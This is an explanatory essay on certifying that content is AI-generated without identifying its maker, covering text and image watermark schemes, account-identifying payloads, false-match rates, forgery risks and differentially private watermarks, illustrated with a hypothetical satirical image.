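# Certifying that content is AI-generated without identifying who generated it

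## What would it mean to certify AI origin and nothing more?

In digital media, provenance is information about where content came from and how it has been changed. Companies that run generative AI systems ("providers") add such information to much of what their systems produce, so that software can later recognise an image, recording or passage of text as AI-generated. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) report in *SynthID-Image* that Google had by then put an invisible mark on more than ten billion images and video frames. Legislators, including those of the European Union and California, have begun to require such marks.

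The same information can expose people. Chandramouli, Jain and Ravi (2026), in *Provenance Without Surveillance*, a conference talk by three Meta employees, call provenance "inherently dual-use": metadata that makes content more transparent can also give away a person's identity, device or way of working. Whether a mark can do one without the other depends on which fact it has to establish, and the word "provenance" covers at least five:

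1. Did an AI system make the content?
2. Which provider's system made it?
3. Which generation event produced it, that is, which single request at which moment?
4. Which account sent the request?
5. Which person was using the account?

Certifying AI origin and nothing more would mean establishing whether an AI system made the content, using evidence anyone can check, without revealing which account or person generated it.

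### One image, five questions

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, someone with a paid account on a commercial image service generates a satirical picture of a government minister asleep on a heap of unpaid hospital bills, then posts it on a social network under a pseudonym. Viewers have a fair interest in knowing that the picture is AI-generated, but the minister's office would also like to know who made it.

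The question "did AI make it?" has a plain answer for this picture, but not for many other files. In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) expect most media to become a mixture of captured and synthetic material. Mixtures also carry a different privacy risk, which is why Chandramouli and colleagues treat AI-assisted edits of a person's own media separately from fully synthetic content. If the satirist had uploaded a photograph from a rally and asked the service to alter it, the file might also have contained traces of the satirist's camera and movements.

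Evidence that content is AI-generated tends to reveal the provider too, because watermark detectors check for a particular system's signal. A watermark can also carry a payload, a number encoded in the signal, which Gowal and colleagues describe using to distinguish between models, customers and users. They call establishing provenance "materially different" from detecting AI content, because detection alone usually leaves the more specific origin unknown.

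A number for the generation event works like the number on a shop receipt. The shop can use it to look up the sale, but a passer-by who finds the receipt cannot.

Identifying an account does not necessarily identify the person who used it. *TRACEMARK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a watermark that traces an edited image to the account that requested it. The software adds a signal specific to the requesting user before the model edits the image, then compares the finished image with a reference pattern for each registered user and returns the closest match. Among 500 users, it returned the right one 87.5% of the time on images from the same pools used for training. Unless the operator adds a rule for rejecting poor matches, it returns a registered user for every image, including images with no watermark. Even a correct match identifies only the requester in the service's own records,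 and Wu and colleagues state that it implies neither authorship nor ownership. A household may share the account, or a thief may have taken it over. Identifying the person requires further records, such as a payment card or a phone number.

### Who might learn the answers

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig et al., 2013), a guide for engineers who write internet standards, defines an "observer" as a party that can collect information from a communication and, unlike an eavesdropper, has at least tacit permission to do so. Five observers matter for the minister's image.

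A member of the public sees one file and has whatever checking tool the provider has released. Someone who collects many files, such as a data broker or a press office with a web scraper, can compare them and learn something even from marks that carry no number. *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026) describes how anyone able to scan a person's public posts for watermarks may infer which topics that person uses AI for, and could use the profile for phishing or to damage the person's reputation.

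The operator of a detector, which may be the provider or another company, receives the file and can see who asked about it. The provider runs the system and holds the accounts. A state that can compel the provider can obtain what the provider knows or can find out, and combine it with its own sources, such as telephone company records.

### Anonymity, pseudonymity and unlinkability

The standard vocabulary comes from *A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010). A person is anonymous to an observer if the observer cannot sufficiently identify that person within a set of people, called the anonymity set. The set contains everyone who, as far as the observer knows, might have done the thing in question. Anonymity is therefore relative to the observer, so the satirist can be anonymous to the public even if the image service knows who they are.

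Anonymity depends on more than the size of the set. Pfitzmann and Hansen suggest Shannon's entropy as a measure. If an observer gives each user *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of having made the image, the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ bits, and it is highest when everyone is equally likely. For ten million users that maximum is log₂ 10,000,000, about 23.3 bits. Suppose instead that the observer gives one cartoonist a probability of one half and spreads the rest evenly over everybody else. The entropy is still about 12.6 bits, the same as for about 6,300 equally likely users, even though there is an even chance that the cartoonist made the image. If the service signs up another ten million customers, the entropy rises but the cartoonist is no safer. Pfitzmann and Hansen make the same point about "likely suspects", and conclude that anonymity needs measuring for individuals as well as for a system as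 a whole.

A pseudonym is an identifier other than a person's real name, such as the satirist's screen name or an account number in a watermark. Pseudonymity, the use of such identifiers, guarantees very little by itself, because the protection depends on who can connect the pseudonym to its holder and how often the holder reuses it. Pfitzmann and Hansen also describe group pseudonyms, which refer to many holders at once. A mark that names only the provider works much like a group pseudonym for all the provider's customers.

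Unlinkability means that an observer cannot sufficiently tell whether two or more items are related, for example whether two images came from the same person. In the simplest case, the probability of a common source stays close to one divided by the number of possible sources. Suppose the satirist also used the account to illustrate a school newsletter published under the satirist's real name. If both images carry the account number, anyone who can read the marks can match them and find the name in the newsletter, without needing a log, a subpoena or a hacker.

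Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that observers do not forget, so anonymity can stay the same or shrink but never grow. They define the anonymity delta as a person's anonymity after an observation minus their anonymity before it. This gives "nothing more" a fairly exact meaning. A mark that certifies only AI origin should exclude the people who did not use the system and leave everyone else as likely as before, relative to one another. The delta still cannot be zero. Before anyone checks the mark, the minister's picture might have come from any AI system or from someone skilled with editing software, and afterwards it is known to have come from a customer of one provider. The satirist loses little anonymity if that provider has ten million customers, but if it has two hundred, naming the provider comes close to accusing the satirist.

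These definitions don't fully fit the satirist's position, because Pfitzmann and Hansen assume that the observer learns nothing about the sender from the content of the message, and content can reveal a great deal. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models single texts, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who had written them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, those with more than 500 posts in the past year. So a caption under the minister's image could identify its writer even if the mark in the image doesn't. The risk falls mainly on people who have published a lot. Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified fewer than 2% of texts by authors it reported not knowing at all.

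### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Provenance systems often use three cryptographic tools. One is the hash, a short string computed from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. With a sound method, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash.

A digital signature relies on two matched numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may hold. Signing software combines the file's hash with the private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if the file has changed since it was signed. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this file but not, as Young and colleagues stress, that the content is true. A signature on the minister's image would be valid even though the minister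 never slept on any bills.

A public key is a number with no name attached, and a signing certificate supplies the name. An organisation called a certificate authority checks who holds the key and signs a statement that the key belongs to a certain company, device or person. Checking software accepts the statement if the authority is on its list of trusted authorities. According to Microsoft's provenance project page, signing under C2PA, an industry standard for provenance records, currently relies on X.509 certificates, the format web browsers use to recognise websites. How much a signature discloses about people depends largely on whose certificate is used, so if the image service signs the picture, the certificate names the service.

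### Where the information sits

A provenance system can store its information in a watermark, in signed metadata or in generation records. A watermark is a signal that software can detect in the content itself, such as in an image's pixels or a text's word choices. Signed metadata is a digitally signed record that travels with the file. C2PA calls this record a Content Credential. Generation records are the provider's logs, which link an output to an account, a time and often a prompt.

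The carriers are often combined. Some social media sites strip metadata from uploaded files, but a watermark usually survives, so designers use it to recover the lost record. Young and colleagues note that a watermark may hold little more than a tracking number for looking up details stored elsewhere. The public part of the mark can then look harmless while all the personal information is in the provider's database.

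### Why a style detector certifies nothing

Some detectors need no carrier and infer AI origin from how an image looks or how a text is written. The best text detectors are now very accurate. Desai and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled one of 9,687 human-written English documents as AI-written, while the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 mislabelled none. Each caught 97% of fully AI-generated texts. Opus 5.5 also identified the right company for 98% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. For images and video, Young and colleagues estimated that good proprietary detectors are roughly 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them.

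Even with error rates that low, a certificate would add evidence that some party acted deliberately. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) contrasts detectors that look for imperfections in AI output with watermarking, in which the provider inserts a signal and the detector returns a p-value, the probability of seeing such content if no watermark were present. The provider can measure beforehand how often unmarked content matches its signal by accident. A style detector measures how closely text resembles the AI output its makers studied or trained it on, and that resemblance drifts as models change. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles as AI, about fifty times its rate on the older documents. The articles appeared after Carbon's release and Pangram had labelled them all human, but nobody could verify who wrote them, so it is unclear which detector was right. Text from Kimi K3, a model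 by the Chinese company Moonshot, was usually mistaken for Claude's.

The surrounding text can also change a detector's verdict. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) reports a few trials with Pangram in which unchanged sentences fell into segments with different provenance labels in different versions of a text. The trials are too few to yield an error rate, but a certificate for a sentence should not become invalid because the sentences around it changed. A style verdict is evidence, sometimes strong, but it comes with no key that a stranger could check and no signer who is accountable for it. Watermarks also have errors and people can forge them, so a watermark alone is weaker than a signature.

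### What each observer could learn from the minister's image

The table compares three marks that the image might carry, on the assumption that anyone can read the mark and that the provider keeps generation records.

| Observer | Only "AI-made" | Generation number | Account number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public | AI origin, usually the provider | Also a number that means nothing without the provider's records | Also a number standing for an unnamed customer |
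| Collector of many files | Which posts under the pseudonym are AI-made | Also which files are copies of one output | Also every marked image from the account, under any name |
| Detector operator | AI origin, and who asked about the image | Also repeat checks of the same output | Also checks of other images from the account |
| Provider | The account only if a search of stored outputs finds a match | Account, time and often the prompt, while the record exists | The account, even after the generation record is gone |
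| State that can compel the provider | Whatever that search finds | The account, then the person through payment or connection data | The same, plus the account's other marked images |

The provider could feasibly search its stored outputs. Gowal and colleagues explored keeping a fingerprint of each generated image, a compact numerical summary that stays similar after small changes, in an internal database, partly as a defence against forged watermarks. If the provider stores each fingerprint with an account number, it can trace the minister's image to an account even though the watermark carries no number. They mention that storage costs and false matches grow with the database, so the provider would need to limit retention, for example by keeping fingerprints only for a set period. Whether the provider could identify the satirist would then depend on how long ago the service made the picture.

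## What can a watermark say, and when does it name an account?

The simplest watermark carries no number. Software with the right key tests a piece of content and reports whether the provider's mark is there. Engineers call this a one-bit watermark because the result is either yes or no.

### A mark made of word choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives a probability to every token that might come next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) uses the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". "Overcast" and "grey" are both likely next words, and readers hardly care which one they get. A text watermark leaves its pattern in low-stakes draws like this.

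*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes the version that is easiest to follow. Before each word, the software feeds a secret key and the preceding word into a random number generator, which splits the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The software then raises the scores of the green words a little and picks the next word at random as usual. This makes a green word more likely when several words fit about equally well, but if only one word fits, it appears whatever its colour. The split changes with the preceding word, so a word that is green in one line may be red in the next, and readers don't notice the pattern.

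Anyone who holds the key can later take the finished text, rebuild the split at every position and count the green words. This needs neither the model nor the prompt. A person who writes without the key lands on green words only by accident, at a rate equal to the green list's share of the vocabulary, γ. For a text of *T* words with *G* green ones, the test statistic is

z = (*G* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ)),

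the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would give.

Suppose the satirist also asks a chatbot for a 200-word mock press release in the minister's voice. If the green list holds half the vocabulary, an unmarked text of that length would have about 100 green words, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7.1. If the detector counts 140, z is 40/7.1, or about 5.7, and an unmarked text would reach that count by chance about eight times in a billion. A genuine release from the minister's office might have 106 green words, for a z below 1, which is ordinary for unmarked text.

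The same proportion of green words is much weaker evidence in a short text. In a 50-word text, 35 green words give a z of 2.8, which about one unmarked text in 300 would reach. Since z grows with the square root of the length, a text has to be four times as long to double it. Editing also weakens the signal. The colour of each word depends on the word before it, so replacing one word disrupts the checks on both that word and the next.

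### SynthID-Text's tournament

The red-green method makes a model slightly favour some words, which can lower the quality of its text. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text doesn't change the model's probabilities, only the source of randomness. Anthropic traces this family of methods to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and compares the methods to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling dice. The moves look random, but someone who knows pi and has a list of the moves could work out how the players chose them.

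*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, called tournament sampling. The software first draws a number of candidate words from the model's own probabilities, possibly with repeats. The key and the last few words of the text then give each candidate a separate value of 0 or 1 for each round. Candidates compete in pairs, the one with the higher value advances, and a coin flip breaks ties. The last candidate left becomes the next word. With the default thirty rounds, a literal tournament would need about a billion candidates per word, so the software calculates the outcome with a formula instead.

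One round with two candidates shows why the odds stay the same. Let "overcast" and "grey" each have a probability of one half. If the key gives both words the same value, each wins half the time. If it gives "grey" a 1 and "overcast" a 0, "grey" wins whenever at least one of the two candidates is "grey", which happens three times in four. If the values are reversed, "grey" wins one time in four. Averaged over many contexts, the probability of "grey" is one half, the same as without a watermark.

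The detector recomputes the values of the words in the text and averages them. Unmarked text averages one half. In marked text, the expected first-round value of a word is ½ + ¼(1 − *c*), where *c* is the probability that two draws produce the same word. In the choice between "overcast" and "grey", *c* is one half and the expected value is 0.625. When the model is certain of the next word, *c* is 1, the expected value falls to one half and the word adds no evidence. Every text watermark of this type therefore depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing words.

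Google tried the method on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked answers.

### Claude's watermark

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would mark their text with a version of SynthID-Text to comply with the EU's AI Act. It has since extended the mark to earlier models. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists models from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2, and warns that six of the older ones may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes the settings that control how much the model varies its words.

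Anthropic states that neither the watermark nor its key would let anyone recover information about a user, an organisation or a conversation. It refers throughout to "our key", in the singular. If one key serves all customers, a positive result can narrow the writer of the mock press release only to people who have used a marked Claude model. The statement covers only the watermark, not any record Anthropic keeps of the conversation.

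The company acknowledges that the test has limits. Short passages contain too few word choices. Factual passages contain few for their length, because only "Mathematica" can follow "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia". Most code also leaves little choice, although its comments can carry the watermark. Text that Claude has only proofread is even harder to detect. If Claude changes 15 words in a 200-word passage, and 70% of the changed words are green on a red-green test, the expected number of green words rises from 100 to 103, which is too small a difference for any detector to distinguish from chance.

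Translation has the opposite effect, since Claude chooses every word of the translated text. If someone writes an essay in Portuguese and has Claude translate it into English, the translation should test positive even though every idea in it is the writer's own. Anthropic therefore describes a positive result as a sign that Claude was probably involved at some point, and says the test cannot distinguish writing from heavy editing.

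Much of the reaction concerned consent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text*, a law firm's note for clients, pointed out that users cannot turn the mark off and that Anthropic disclosed it in an update to its help centre. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka questioned why a European rule should put a mark on everyone's text. Anthropic says it has no durable way yet to limit the mark by region. Raschka also complained in a video that the company had explained at length why it was adding the watermark but not how the method works.

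*Spymarks, not Watermarks* (2026), an essay on the website brand, proposes the word "spymark" for any hidden signal that makes a person's work traceable without their knowledge or consent. It illustrates the danger with eight word choices that spell out a database number, 173, which could point to a record with an author and a time. Such a mark is possible, but the essay says its example is fictional, and it offers no evidence that Google or Anthropic writes numbers into text. Users may well object to a hidden mark that uses one key for all customers, but such a mark does not trace them.

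### How a text mark could name someone without carrying a number

A provider could use the red-green method unchanged but give each account its own key. Readers would see no difference, and a detector with one key would still return a yes or a no. But a provider that tested a text against every key would find the account whose key matches.

For the 200-word press release, each wrong key has about eight chances in a billion of producing 140 or more green words. A provider with a billion accounts should therefore expect about eight innocent accounts to fit as well as the right one. At 400 words with the same share of green words, the expected number drops to about four in ten million. A newspaper column would be long enough to single out one account in a billion, if its writer did not edit the model's words.

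Outsiders can partly check a provider's claim that all accounts share one watermark key. The key and the preceding words determine which continuations the software favours, so accounts with the same key should show the same small preferences when they continue the same words many times. If researchers open several accounts and find matching preferences, those accounts share a key. The test does not cover accounts the researchers do not control, and the provider could change keys afterwards.

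### Room for a number in an image

Marks that identify the holder of a particular copy are older than generative AI. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (Fernandez, 2025) describes film studios that trace leaked films to the copy they came from, and cinema watermarks that can trace an illegal recording to the theatre, seat and time. An image generator can do the same by putting an account number in the watermark's payload. A 30-bit payload has 2³⁰ possible values, enough to number a billion accounts.

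Current image watermarks can hold far more than that. Gowal and colleagues report that SynthID-O, the version of its image watermark that Google supplies to partners, holds 136 bits in a 512 by 512 pixel image. They list competing methods that hold 32 to 256 bits. *InvisMark*, whose code Microsoft has published, also holds 256 bits, enough for a universally unique identifier (a standard 128-bit serial number) plus bits for error correction.

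A watermark needs spare bits for error correction because compression and cropping damage it. Gowal and colleagues distinguish bit accuracy, the share of individual bits decoded correctly, from code accuracy, the share of images whose whole payload is decoded correctly. If each bit is decoded correctly 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 136-bit payload survives intact in only about a quarter of images. The hypothetical mark in the spymark essay therefore uses 64 bits for a database number and 72 for error correction. The essay's arithmetic is sound, and a mark of this size could number every account many times over.

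Gowal and colleagues write that a payload can distinguish users, among other things, but they do not publish what it contains in images from Google's own products. The essay's warning that the signal "can encode database identifiers that map to your identity" therefore describes what a watermark could carry, and does not show that Google's watermarks identify accounts.

An outsider has little chance of finding out whether a watermark identifies an account. Google's system can detect the mark without reading its payload, so a public checking tool could correctly report "made with Google AI" whether or not the payload also holds an account number. Comparing images from two accounts would not help, because the watermark's pattern is designed to vary with the picture, and a difference in pixels would reveal nothing about an account number. For a service that runs entirely on the provider's computers,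 the main evidence of what the payload holds is the provider's own statement.

### Matching a mark to an account

*Watermark-Based Attribution of AI-Generated Content* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a provider puts an account mark in every image. In the paper's design, the service assigns each account a 64-bit string when its owner registers and embeds that string in everything the account generates.

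Two accounts with similar strings are easy to confuse, so ideally each new account would get the string that differs most from all existing ones. Jiang and colleagues prove that finding this string is NP-hard, which means nobody knows an efficient way to do it. Their software starts from a random string and searches for a good one in the limited time that registration allows.

To trace an image, a decoder reads 64 bits from it, and the software compares them with every account's string to find the account that matches best. If the fraction of matching bits reaches a threshold, normally 0.9 (58 of the 64 bits), the software labels the image AI-generated and attributes it to that account. Below the threshold, it attributes the image to no account.

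When the accounts' strings are far enough apart, detecting the watermark also identifies the account. In the main experiment, the closest strings differed in about 14 positions. A decoded string within 6 errors of one account's string is therefore at least about 8 errors away from every other, so an image that passes the threshold is almost always matched to the right account. A provider that uses such a scheme does not decide separately whether to identify the user.

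Jiang and colleagues tested the scheme with 100,000 simulated users on images from Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E 2. When images were unaltered, the software attributed more than 94% of every user's images to the right account, and fewer than 0.1% of users had a rate below 98%. The average rate was 99.8% in one setting, and it rose to 100% when the software took a majority vote over several images known to come from the same user. Accuracy stayed close to perfect with a million users, and a calculation for 100 million gave similar results. JPEG compression had little effect on accuracy until the quality setting fell below about 40.

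TRACEMARK found the right account less often than Jiang and colleagues did, and among far fewer users. But its signal had to survive a model's edit of the whole picture, while Jiang and colleagues mostly tested marks that the service adds during or after generation.

### How often an innocent account matches

The decoder returns 64 bits for any image, including a photograph that never went near an AI system. By luck, those bits may resemble somebody's mark. Suppose a provider has assigned random 64-bit marks to a billion accounts and tolerates up to *t* wrong bits. The expected number of accounts that match an unmarked image is

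10⁹ × [C(64, 0) + C(64, 1) + … + C(64, *t*)] / 2⁶⁴,

where C(64, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* bits are wrong. For *t* = 3 the bracket holds 1 + 64 + 2,016 + 41,664, or 43,745 strings. Divided by 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, and multiplied by a billion, that gives about 2.4 in a million.

A provider may want to tolerate more errors, because passing through several apps damages images. The table's middle column is for damage that flips each bit of a genuine mark with 10% probability.

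| Wrong bits tolerated | Damaged images that still match their own account | Expected innocent matches per unmarked image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 0.0000024 |
| 6 | 54% | 0.0045 |
| 10 | 95% | 10 |

If the provider tolerates ten wrong bits, it recovers nearly all the damaged images, but every ordinary photograph also matches about ten customers. Even at the strict setting, a platform that checked a million unmarked images against the billion accounts would expect two or three false matches. If it allowed six wrong bits, as Jiang and colleagues did, it would expect about 4,500.

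A longer mark solves most of this. With 136 random bits and the same error rate (21 wrong bits), the expected number of innocent matches falls from ten to about 0.00000003. The longer mark also eliminates confusion between customers. With random 64-bit marks, a billion accounts would include about 1,200 pairs whose marks differ in three bits or fewer, which is why Jiang and colleagues spaced theirs apart.

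The sum gives an average over accounts, but some accounts may get more false matches than others. Gowal and colleagues warn that decoded bits do not behave like fair coin flips, and Jiang and colleagues found the same in non-AI images. If photographs of a certain kind tend to decode to similar strings, an account whose mark is close to those strings will get false matches while most accounts get none.

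Jiang and colleagues derive a general upper limit on the share of unmarked images that falsely match an account, and it allows for such bias. With 64 bits, their threshold, 100 million accounts and a bias of five percentage points, the limit is about 6%. They call it loose, and the rate they measured was close to zero, but they tested only 1,000 images, too few to reveal an error that occurs once in 100,000.

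### Users who pool their texts

People can also try to defeat account marks by working together, a problem copyright owners encountered long ago. Two people with differently marked copies of the same film can splice them together to try to make a copy that identifies neither of them. Chatbot users can try the same thing by mixing passages from each other's output.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach, 2024) describes a text watermark that still works in this case. Each account gets a long string of bits, called a codeword, and the provider holds two keys for every position, one for 0 and one for 1. For each stretch of text, the software picks a position at random and applies an ordinary one-bit watermark with the key that matches the account's bit there. A detector that tries all the keys on a long enough text can recover much of the codeword.

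If two users mix their texts, the detector recovers a mixture of their codewords. Where the codewords agree, it can find only the shared bit, and where they differ, it may find either bit or both. The codewords come from a fingerprinting code, which researchers developed to trace pirated copies. With very high probability, a mixture will implicate at least one person who contributed to it and nobody who did not. To guarantee this, the best-known codes of this type need codewords whose length grows with the square of the number of people who may collude.

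The scheme also keeps the one-bit test, so a short excerpt shows only that the model wrote it, while a longer one identifies the account. Cohen and colleagues prove that this holds when users send many prompts and adapt each one to earlier answers, as people do with chatbots. Most earlier proofs left this case out. Someone might post short comments under a pseudonym for months without any one of them being long enough to identify the account. But if a collector gathered the comments into one file, the provider could have enough text to name the account.

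### The identifier in Microsoft Paint

*Microsoft Paint and Photos Embed Server-Issued GUIDs as Invisible Watermarks* (Li, 2026) reports that Paint writes a 16-byte identifier into the pixels of AI-generated images. Xusheng Li, a developer at the software-analysis company Vector 35, found this by taking apart the copy of Paint that comes with Windows. Anthropic's announcement had helped prompt the search. Li had also noticed that the component that adds Paint's visible Copilot logo was 1.67 megabytes, suspiciously large for such a simple job.

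On Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models, Paint generates images on the user's own machine but first sends the prompt to a Microsoft server for moderation. The server returns a revised prompt and a 128-bit globally unique identifier (GUID), and Paint adds the GUID to the finished image as a hidden mark. Turning off the visible logo does not remove this mark. If the marking fails, Paint reports an error and withholds the image.

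Li also worked out the format. Paint puts a fixed byte before the identifier and a checksum after it, for a total of 144 bits, and repeats every bit at least three times across the image. If an unmarked picture decoded to random bits, it would pass both the fixed byte and the checksum about once in 65,536 tries. It would still have to contain a GUID that Microsoft had issued. Even with ten billion identifiers issued, the chance of that is about 3 in 10²⁹. A coincidental match, the main worry with tolerant matching of 64-bit marks, is therefore negligible here if Microsoft looks up the exact identifier.

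CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the identifier is unique to each generation request. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Paint and Photos apps add invisible watermark to AI-generated content* distinguishes it from the identifier that Microsoft gives to a device. Two pictures from the same person should therefore carry different identifiers, so someone who has both cannot use the watermarks to connect them.

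Office Watch's *Microsoft AI Images can Carry Your Personal ID Tag* (2026) calls the number a per-user tracking tag. Li's analysis does not establish this, because it traces the number from the server into the picture and cannot show what the server keeps. The case for a link to the user rests on other facts. Office Watch reports that Paint's image generator requires a Microsoft account, and that each request includes an identifier from the previous one, which lets Microsoft connect consecutive prompts in a session. Microsoft's *Use Image Creator in Paint to generate AI art* says that the company collects user and device identifiers along with prompts to prevent abuse, but does not store the generated images.

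Microsoft's help page says the images carry a C2PA manifest that helps people recognise them as AI-generated. Office Watch complains that the company has not fully explained what the identifiers do, and reports that the number in the pixels also appears in that manifest. An ordinary Content Credentials reader may then show the number to anyone, but connecting it to an account would require a table that matches numbers to requests, which Microsoft has the data to build.

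### When a mark points to the wrong person

Watermarks can be removed, and they can also be forged on content that the supposed maker never touched. Jiang and colleagues consider it easy to forge a particular user's mark with full access to the watermarking system and difficult without it. That difficulty gives some protection against strangers, but less against an employee of the provider or someone who has stolen the system.

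An expert might correctly tell a court that an innocent account matches an unmarked image only 2.4 times in a million, but that figure measures coincidental matches and assumes that nobody tried to frame the accused. It also applies to one image checked against one list of accounts. If an investigator found the suspect by running a million unmarked images through the detector, there would be about two or three matches by chance. Watermarks that only the provider can produce would make framing harder, and who is allowed to check for a mark affects how easily people can forge one.

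A person who denies making a picture also cannot test it alone, because the provider holds the key, the decoder and the account list. Their best evidence is likely to be the generation record, which may show that the account made no request at the time or asked for something quite different. The fingerprint database that Gowal and colleagues explored could also help, because a picture with a forged mark should match nothing in it. Microsoft's decision not to keep Paint's images protects users' privacy, but it would leave a framed user with only the stored prompt and no original image to point to.

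## What does checking for a mark reveal?

The satirist who made the minister's picture stays anonymous among the provider's customers because neither the one-bit watermark nor anything else in the picture identifies them. Essays, job applications and newspaper columns usually carry the author's name, so finding a watermark in one reveals that AI wrote at least part of a known person's text. This would be true of Claude's watermark even if it contains no information about users, as Anthropic says.

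The person who runs the test can lose privacy too. If only the provider holds the detection key, checking a document means sending it to the provider.

### Counting AI texts without exposing their authors

Some people need to know only how much of a collection of text is AI-generated. A journal, for example, may want to know what share of its peer reviews came from chatbots, but not which ones. Han and Hashimoto (2026), in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*, propose a watermark that supports an accurate count over thousands of texts but gives very little evidence about any one of them. They also argue that precise watermarks lead users who fear exposure to have another model paraphrase the text, which can erase most of the signal.

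The idea comes from survey research. People often lie when a researcher asks whether they have ever used illegal drugs. In randomised response, a method that S. L. Warner published in 1965, each respondent privately uses a spinner that sometimes requires a false answer. Suppose it does so 27% of the time. A "yes" then proves little about the person who gave it, who can always say the spinner required it. The researcher can still correct the total, because the rate of false answers is known.

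Local differential privacy measures this kind of protection. For watermarks, Han and Hashimoto compare two probabilities for every possible text *y*. One is *p*(*y*), the probability that the model would write *y* without a watermark. The other is *q*(*y* | *k*), the probability that it would write *y* with a watermark under the key *k*. The watermark is ε-locally differentially private if, for every key and every text,

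e^(−ε) · *p*(*y*) ≤ *q*(*y* | *k*) ≤ e^ε · *p*(*y*).

The smaller ε is, the less anyone can learn from the mark, even with the key. At ε = 1, the two probabilities differ by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The satirist's 200-word press release far exceeds this limit. If marked text averages 70% green words, finding 140 in the release multiplies the odds that it carries the mark by about 14 million.

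SynthID-Text also breaks the limit, even though it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged when averaged over all possible keys. A detector holds one particular key, and under that key the probabilities shift enough for detection to work.

### One colour for a whole text

The red-green method reveals so much because every word adds a little evidence. Han and Hashimoto instead give the whole text a single colour. Their software puts the text and a secret key through a hash function to get a 128-bit number, and the text is green if that number is in the lower half of the possible range. About half of all texts, including those written without AI, are therefore green.

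To mark an answer, the software generates it as usual and checks its colour. It delivers every green answer. It delivers a red answer with probability e^(−ε), which is 37% at ε = 1, and otherwise discards it and generates a new one. In the experiments, the software stopped after 20 attempts and delivered the last answer whatever its colour.

At ε = 1, half of all attempts give the user a green answer and another 18% give the user a red one. Green answers therefore make up 0.50/0.68, or 73%, of the answers users see. An answer takes about 1.5 attempts on average, which agrees with the measurements, so the mark increases the computation needed to generate text by roughly half. The service also cannot show the user the hashed part of an answer until the software has accepted it.

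### Ten thousand essays

Suppose an exam board collects 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 3,000. About 73% of those 3,000 are green, along with half of the other 7,000, for a total of 5,693. The board does not know the true share, but it can work backwards from the count:

(0.5693 − 0.5) / (0.731 − 0.5) ≈ 0.30.

Chance variation gives this estimate a margin of about four percentage points either way.

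Before the test, a single essay picked at random has a 30% chance of being AI-written. A red result lowers that chance to 19%. A green result is 1.46 times as likely for an AI essay as for a human one (73% against 50%), so it raises the chance to about 39%, which is still too low for a teacher to fairly accuse a student.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of ε, on the assumption that the model has plenty of freedom in what it writes.

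| ε | AI essays that are green | Chance that a green essay is AI-written | Chance that a red essay is AI-written | Margin on the board's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 35% | 24% | ±8 points |
| 1 | 73% | 39% | 19% | ±4 points |
| 2 | 88% | 43% | 9% | ±2.5 points |
| 3 | 95% | 45% | 4% | ±2 points |

The third column levels off because half of the human-written essays are green at any ε, so a green result can at most double the odds that an essay is AI-generated. A red result can be much more informative, and at ε = 3 it nearly rules out AI generation.

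### Where the count goes wrong

Han and Hashimoto tested the method on four small open models. In mixtures of 2,000 passages of web text at ε = 1, the estimates were off by less than half a percentage point on average, and 90% fell within about seven points either side. At ε = 3, that band shrank to about three points. In a harder test, with only 100 essays all answering the same prompt, the root-mean-square error at ε = 2 was about 11 points. With errors of this size, a journal with 2,000 reviews could not tell 2% AI use from none.

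Results were worse for computer code because a model has fewer ways to write it. If the model always gives the same answer, discarding drafts cannot change that answer's colour.

Editing also makes the count too low. Changing a single word in the hashed passage gives the text a new, random colour, so an edited AI essay is green half the time, like a human one. If half of the students who used AI had changed a word, the exam board would have found 15% instead of 30%. Han and Hashimoto leave this problem to future work.

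The protection also weakens when one person publishes many marked texts. A columnist who publishes an AI-written column every week for a year can expect about 38 green columns out of 52, against 26 for a colleague who writes unaided. If 30% of columnists used AI this way, a count of 38 would raise the probability that this columnist was one of them from 30% to about 99%. Some survey systems avoid the problem by drawing one random answer for each person and repeating it every time. Han and Hashimoto explain that a watermark cannot do the same because the software does not control human writing. Texts written by people would still be half green, so a writer whose texts always had the same colour would stand out.

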